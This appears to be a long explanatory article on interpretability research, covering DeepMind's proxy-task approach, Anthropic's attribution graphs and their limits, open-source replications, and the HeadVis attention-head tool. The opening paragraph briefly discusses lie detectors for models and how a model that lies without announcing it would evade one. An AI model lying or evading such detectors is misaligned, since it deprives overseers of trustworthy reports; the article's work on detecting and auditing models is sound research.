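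The team acknowledges that task scores can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would get a perfect score on a test where every lying model writes this, but it would miss models that lie without writing it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that work on a model's internals has to compete with methods that ignore them and need fewer resources, so the projects that survive are the ones that outperform those methods, whether or not they produce understanding. A commenter on the original post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have planned their discoveries by asking what use they would be.

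These objections apply most strongly to the early stage of research, when nobody knows what to measure. DeepMind's team lets researchers follow their curiosity for a set period, ideally about two weeks, before they have to show that what they found helps with some task. The team reports that Lindsey works somewhat differently, exploring freely until an explanation emerges and using objective tasks mainly as a final check. DeepMind's researchers consider Lindsey's team unusually good at this and don't expect most readers to be able to copy it.

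The curve detector study took months, so it would have needed an extension under DeepMind's rule. Its researchers could have made a good case for one, because DeepMind's team accepts a prediction that could turn out false as a proxy task, and the study made such a prediction about rotated arcs. The choice of network would have been harder to defend. The team holds work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard because those models' quirks may not occur in the most advanced systems, and it would probably object to a 2014 image classifier for the same reason.

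## Attribution graphs and HeadVis, 2025 and 2026

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to a language model's output on one prompt, with weighted arrows between them. On March 27, 2025, Anthropic published two papers about its method for making these graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains and tests the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

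Attribution graphs can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why an attention head moved it. In May 2026, Anthropic published HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying attention heads, and used it to show that two heads did more than their names suggested.

### Building a readable substitute

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do something similar, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

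To find out, researchers need parts they can read. They train a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, but a transcoder takes what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out, using a few active features. It therefore describes what the layer does as well as what it represents. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

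ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ aℓ,

where aₖ lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and Wₖ→ℓ sets how much they add at layer ℓ. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token.

Replacing all the neurons with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". Ameisen and colleagues tested one on a small 18-layer model, and its most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of cases. They left out tokens that were very easy for the original model to predict, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

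That is still too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers make two corrections for each prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the features don't predict. If a neuron layer's true output in some direction is 10 and the features account for 7, an error node contributes the other 3.

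The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two compute it in the same way.

### From a raw graph to six boxes

The nodes of the raw graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely outputs. Each arrow's weight is the activation of the node it starts from, multiplied by the strength of the connection. Suppose a "Texas" feature has three inputs:

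| Source | Activation × connection | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 3 × 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Error node | 1 × (−0.1) | −0.1 |

The values on the arrows add up to 2.5, and if that is above the feature's threshold, the feature's activation is 2.5. The sum is exact because the researchers have fixed the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream.

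Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of each node's inputs and converts them into shares of the total. In the example, "Dallas" provides 2.0 of the 2.7 total input to "Texas", or 74 percent. If "Texas" provides half the input to "Austin", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a 37 percent influence on "Austin". The program adds up the influence of all such paths and keeps the nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the total. It then prunes the remaining arrows similarly. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500.

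How much to prune is a judgment about what a reader can cope with. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of the invented International Advanced Security Group:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. A graph with 27 nodes is easier to read than one with 236, but it explains much less.

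Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers label the features and group them by hand into "supernodes". For the Dallas prompt, they read each feature's top-activating examples and the tokens it promotes. One feature fires on landmarks in central Texas but also strongly promotes the token "Austin", so they put it in a "say Austin" group. Another fires on text about Texas law and government. Law has nothing to do with the question, so they put this feature in a general "Texas" group. The "capital" group includes features that respond to words for a capital in several languages.

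The published diagram has six boxes: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Its main path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", while "capital" activates "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". A shortcut runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to use both the path through "Texas" and the shortcut.

Each step makes the diagram easier to read by discarding something:

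| Step | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Replacing neurons with features | Any computation the features don't capture, which becomes unreadable error nodes |
| Fixing the attention patterns | The reasons why heads looked where they did |
| Pruning | Weaker nodes and arrows |
| Grouping | Differences between the features in a box |
| Drawing the final diagram | Error nodes and routine features, such as those that mark a prompt as being about mathematics |

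The first two losses come from the method, but the last two depend on the researchers' judgment. Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping features automatically and found no method that worked for every case. They didn't measure how much of the model's behavior the final diagrams explain, because they had deliberately left out necessary but uninteresting parts. This is reasonable for teaching, but readers of a six-box diagram have no score showing how much is missing. Lindsey and colleagues link their simplified diagrams to the detailed graphs so that readers can look for themselves.

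### Checking the Dallas diagram

The graph describes the replacement model, so any claim about Haiku has to be tested on Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups of features, then changed the activations of one group at a time. When they set the "Dallas" features to −2 times their usual value, the "Texas" features switched off, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model's top answers became Albany (34 percent) and Sacramento (33 percent). The model still named state capitals but no longer favored the capital of Texas, as the diagram predicts.

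In a more demanding test, they suppressed the "Texas" features and added features they had found with similar prompts about other places:

| Features added | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

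If Haiku had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California would not have changed the answer. The result is very good evidence that the model can use an intermediate step. It is weaker evidence of how much the memorized link normally contributes, because the researchers pushed the "Texas" features well below zero instead of switching them off. They often had to do this to change an answer, and suspect the reason is that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

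Some agreement between a graph and an experiment is also automatic. The researchers held the neurons' outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer had to match the graph. They usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The informative results come further along the chain, especially in the model's answer.

Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of switching the first feature off. The rank correlation was 0.72, high enough to make the graphs a useful source of hypotheses. But when the researchers disturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later and increasingly differently after that, so long chains of arrows are less reliable than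 short ones.

Cross-layer features make this harder to notice because they shorten the chains. On a prompt asking which country is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb, the average path was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer features and 3.7 with single-layer features. The single-layer graph contained "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph merged these repeated steps, which made it much easier to read, but also less accurate if the original model really does repeat them.

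### Why there were two papers

*Circuit Tracing* presents the method and its validation, with a few illustrative examples, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses the method for ten studies of Haiku's behavior. In its announcement, Anthropic compared the first to developing a microscope and the second to the biology seen through it. The work was probably split into two papers because few readers want all of it. Someone curious about how a model writes poetry, for example, doesn't need the pruning equations that someone building a transcoder would.

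Readers who stop at the case studies miss most of the measurements of how far the graphs can be trusted, because those are in the other paper. Lindsey and colleagues partly make up for this by putting their main warnings in the introduction.

Their poetry study best shows why the method is useful. It used the carrot-and-rabbit couplet that Anthropic later used to test machine-written explanations. The graph showed "rabbit" and "habit" features already active on the line break before the second line, although the team had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme at the end of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". Adding a "green" feature changed the final word only when they added it at the line break. A researcher testing the original guess might have found some evidence for it and never looked at the line break. The team found such planning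 features in only about half of the poems it investigated, and claims only that planning happens in particular examples.

The addition study in *Circuit Tracing* gives a useful reason to be cautious about feature labels. For the problem 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. To see what each feature did, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activation on every one in a square grid, with one number on each axis. A feature that detects a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and one that detects final digits appears as regularly spaced dots.

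These pictures revealed many mistakes in the labels the team had written from ordinary text examples. The team had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 32 + 53. The researchers point out that such mistakes must be much more common for subjects like refusals, where nobody can draw the complete grid.

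### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to pin down. The successes they published come from that quarter, and even in these they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The estimate also depends on which prompts they chose, most of them short and many designed to have a clear answer.

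The method works badly in several situations:

- The prompt is longer than about a hundred tokens, or the reasoning takes many steps.
- The wording is unusual. On a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.
- The question is why a model didn't do something, since the graphs normally include only active features.
- The answer copies an earlier word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt", the graph connects the first "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" but leaves out the matching of "Aunt" with "Aunt".

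The last failure comes from holding attention patterns fixed, and it is especially serious for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because of the tokens near option B, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which is the main thing a reader would want to know.

Reading a graph also takes skill. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes, but understanding the overall picture usually takes one to two hours, not counting experiments. Dunefsky and colleagues, among others, had already computed similar graphs. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw data of little use without an interactive interface, and they consider theirs one of their most important contributions. It lets a researcher follow paths, view a feature's examples and group features.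 Readers can follow the paper's results without the interface, but they then see only the groups Lindsey and colleagues chose.

The team also acknowledged that if an auditor searched a model with these graphs and found nothing wrong, this would be only slight evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

### Open tools and replications

Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for making attribution graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it in the company's fellowship program, and Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, added a website where anyone can generate graphs. The library first supported two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. It uses the same graph display as the original papers and lets users change a feature's activation and see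 how the output changes.

Ready-made transcoders matter because training one takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. A student with a web browser can skip this training only by studying a model for which someone else has already trained a transcoder.

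Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later introduced a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. By then, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. EleutherAI had written its own library, and Goodfire had built a private version for its replication. That replication studied a known mechanism, the "greater than" circuit that makes GPT-2 complete a range of dates with a later year.

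The review concludes that these groups reproduced many of the original findings, and that their graphs were sensible but had gaps and unreadable parts. This is a better record than the car circuit from *Zoom In* had after six years. But the replications tested the method on small models, where the behavior was often less interesting, and outsiders can't repeat the studies of Haiku without its weights. The groups also weren't entirely independent, since two of the original authors, Ameisen and Lindsey, mentored the people who wrote the main library.

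Working with the method also exposed new problems. The joint review compares a graph to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Other researchers had also found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. The attribution graphs for addition contain no helix and instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as the one for 6 and 9. Both descriptions can predict the right answers, but the reviewers think that transcoders may "shatter" geometric shapes into separate pieces because training doesn't reward them for preserving the shapes. If so, the neat division into boxes in the addition diagram comes partly from the transcoders.

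The reviewers also tried training transcoders to bring the whole replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. On GPT-2, a standard measure of the difference between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. However, this did not make the graphs explain the model better. The replacement score, which measures how much of a graph's influence can be traced back to the prompt without passing through error nodes, dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

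Coverage outside the research community mostly concerned the case studies and varied in its caution. One news summary had the headline *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, which is broader than anything the papers claim, although its subheading said only that Claude "shows signs" of such reasoning. The summary credited the model with the steps in the Dallas graph but also described experiments that tested the causes. In the blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison wrote more carefully that a study of three languages was "hinting at" some generalization. These examples don't show that journalists generally dropped the caveats. The Dallas diagram is easy to retell correctly, but it is harder to convey that most prompts don't produce anything so clear.

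### How HeadVis displays a head

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built HeadVis to study one attention head across many texts, whereas an attribution graph covers many features on one prompt. They built it because heads often behave differently on ordinary text than on the narrow task for which researchers first studied them. They used it on heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then about a year and a half old.

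The first screen is a scatter plot of all the heads, which users can arrange by layer or by measures such as how strongly a head acts like an induction head. Clicking on a head brings up passages of text. The color of each token shows the largest share of attention it gives to any single token, and hovering over a token shows where that attention goes. Users can then check which pair of features made the head attend there (its QK circuit) and which features it copied (its OV circuit).

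In one passage of verse, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head would need an earlier "gleam", but this one matches the vowel sound. The match pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, which makes a new line more likely after "gleam". Luger and colleagues invite readers to guess where each token will attend before hovering over it.

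### Two heads with misleading names

Anthropic's researchers had earlier described one early-layer head as measuring line width, because it looks from one line break to the previous one and helps the model keep track of a line's length. In HeadVis, it turned out to do three things:

| Text | Where the head looks |
|---|---|
| Line breaks | From a line break to an earlier one |
| Years such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776" | From "776" to "1" |
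| Long words such as "interpretability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |

To check that these were separate behaviors, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's internal activations along the directions in which they vary most. The three behaviors formed three clusters. The researchers treat such plots as hints, since activations can form separate clusters without affecting what the head does. But the clusters agreed with the text examples, and few examples fell outside the three groups.

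The head is therefore polysemantic, but this isn't necessarily superposition. A head can write different kinds of information to the residual stream in different directions, so a later layer can distinguish them using that head alone. A neuron, by contrast, always writes in the same direction, so later layers also need the outputs of other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

When the team put each year from 1000 to 1999 into the same sentence, the head responded strongly only up to 1986. The attention patterns and the features had both suggested that it handled the whole range, so a label like "years from 1000 to 1999" would have seemed correct to anyone browsing the examples.

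The second head was known for answering multiple-choice questions, but none of its top-activating examples were multiple-choice questions, which make up only a small part of ordinary text. It also worked on code for classifying sentiment and on a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attended from where the model was about to produce something to earlier content the model had marked as relevant, then copied information from there. "Answer selection" seems to be one instance of a more general function, which the researchers describe as identifying what the text is about to mention again.

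This head's activations formed a single cloud with no clusters. The features differed from case to case, but the head's QK circuit treated them as similar. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one thing, though they aren't fully convinced. They had looked at only a handful of examples this closely, and their description was too vague to test, since "looks at relevant content" could fit almost any useful head. A better description would have to specify which content the head will ignore.

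### The city that doesn't belong

For the last head, the examples were even less helpful. Its most common tokens were names of places, with some people and teams, but the connections seemed arbitrary. It attended from the Knicks to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from the Nets to Kidd, although he is better known as a Net. In another passage, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having a real laugh.

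The researchers then tested the head on sentences they wrote themselves. From "Madrid", the head attended to the footballer Messi and not to Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. The head seemed not to attend to words associated with the one it was attending from.

To test this, they generated 185 sentences that placed five cities in one country, although one of the cities was in another. In 98 percent of the sentences, or about 181, the word for the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. By chance, this would have happened in about 37.

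Luger and colleagues call this "same-set suppression". The name implies that the head lowers attention to the cities in the country instead of raising attention to the foreign one, and their measurements of the QK circuit support this. The average cosine similarity between a country token's query and a city token's key was −0.47 for cities in that country and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. Lowering the home cities' scores can be enough to direct most of the attention to the foreign city. For example, if the four home cities each scored −2, the foreign city scored 0, and there were no other words, the foreign city would get about 65 percent of the attention and each home city about 9 percent.

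This is strong evidence for what the head does in such sentences. But when the team went back to the ordinary examples with this explanation in mind, many still didn't fit it. Some weren't about places, and others mentioned places from only one region.

The Ivory Coast passage, which was about a trip to Zambia, showed one reason why. It mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "Chikumbuso" and written Zambian features at the position of "a". The later head was responding to those features, which nobody could see from the text. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10.

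The median for the other 51 African countries the researchers tried was 0.27. This is well above the figure for Zambia, as the theory predicts, but far below the 0.87 for Ivory Coast. The team had started from a striking example, so a typical one was likely to be weaker. Something specific to Ivory Coast probably also contributes to the gap, and the researchers say they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

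### Asking a figure questions

In the HeadVis paper, prepared examples were enough to show that the line width head had three functions. The more precise findings (the cutoff at 1986, the foreign cities and the replacement of Ivory Coast) all came from text written or edited as a test. A skeptical reader who can enter their own text, as on Neuronpedia's feature pages, can look for counterexamples to the author's description.

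Typed sentences can mislead too. The answer selection head got too narrow a name because it was studied on a neat set of multiple-choice questions, and 185 sentences about cities could lead to the same mistake with the last head. Luger and colleagues avoided this by going back to ordinary text, where their rule explained only part of what they saw. Typed sentences and ordinary text each help correct mistakes made by relying on the other, so a tool that offers only one leaves its users open to those mistakes.

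The public release mostly offers browsing. Anthropic published the display code and a description of how to connect it to a model, but users have to build the parts that collect the data and answer queries. Users also can't enter a custom sentence or rank all the heads by how strongly they connect two chosen tokens. The team used the first feature to discover same-set suppression and the second to explain the Ivory Coast passage. The public display in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* release is also simpler than the one the team used and lacks some of the analysis tools.

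Anthropic also hosts a demonstration with all the heads of Gemma 3 1B and some of Haiku's. For a few Haiku examples, readers can inspect feature-level explanations that the team computed in advance. They can't check the 98 percent result on the same head, because that requires running the model.

Neuronpedia has made browsing easier by offering HeadVis for the larger Gemma-3-12B-IT, with heads searchable by measures such as induction score. Each head has its own web address, so a critic can link to one that contradicts a published claim. Users can also embed a head's page elsewhere or download its data. The release doesn't support custom test sentences, but anyone who can run an open model can try their own.
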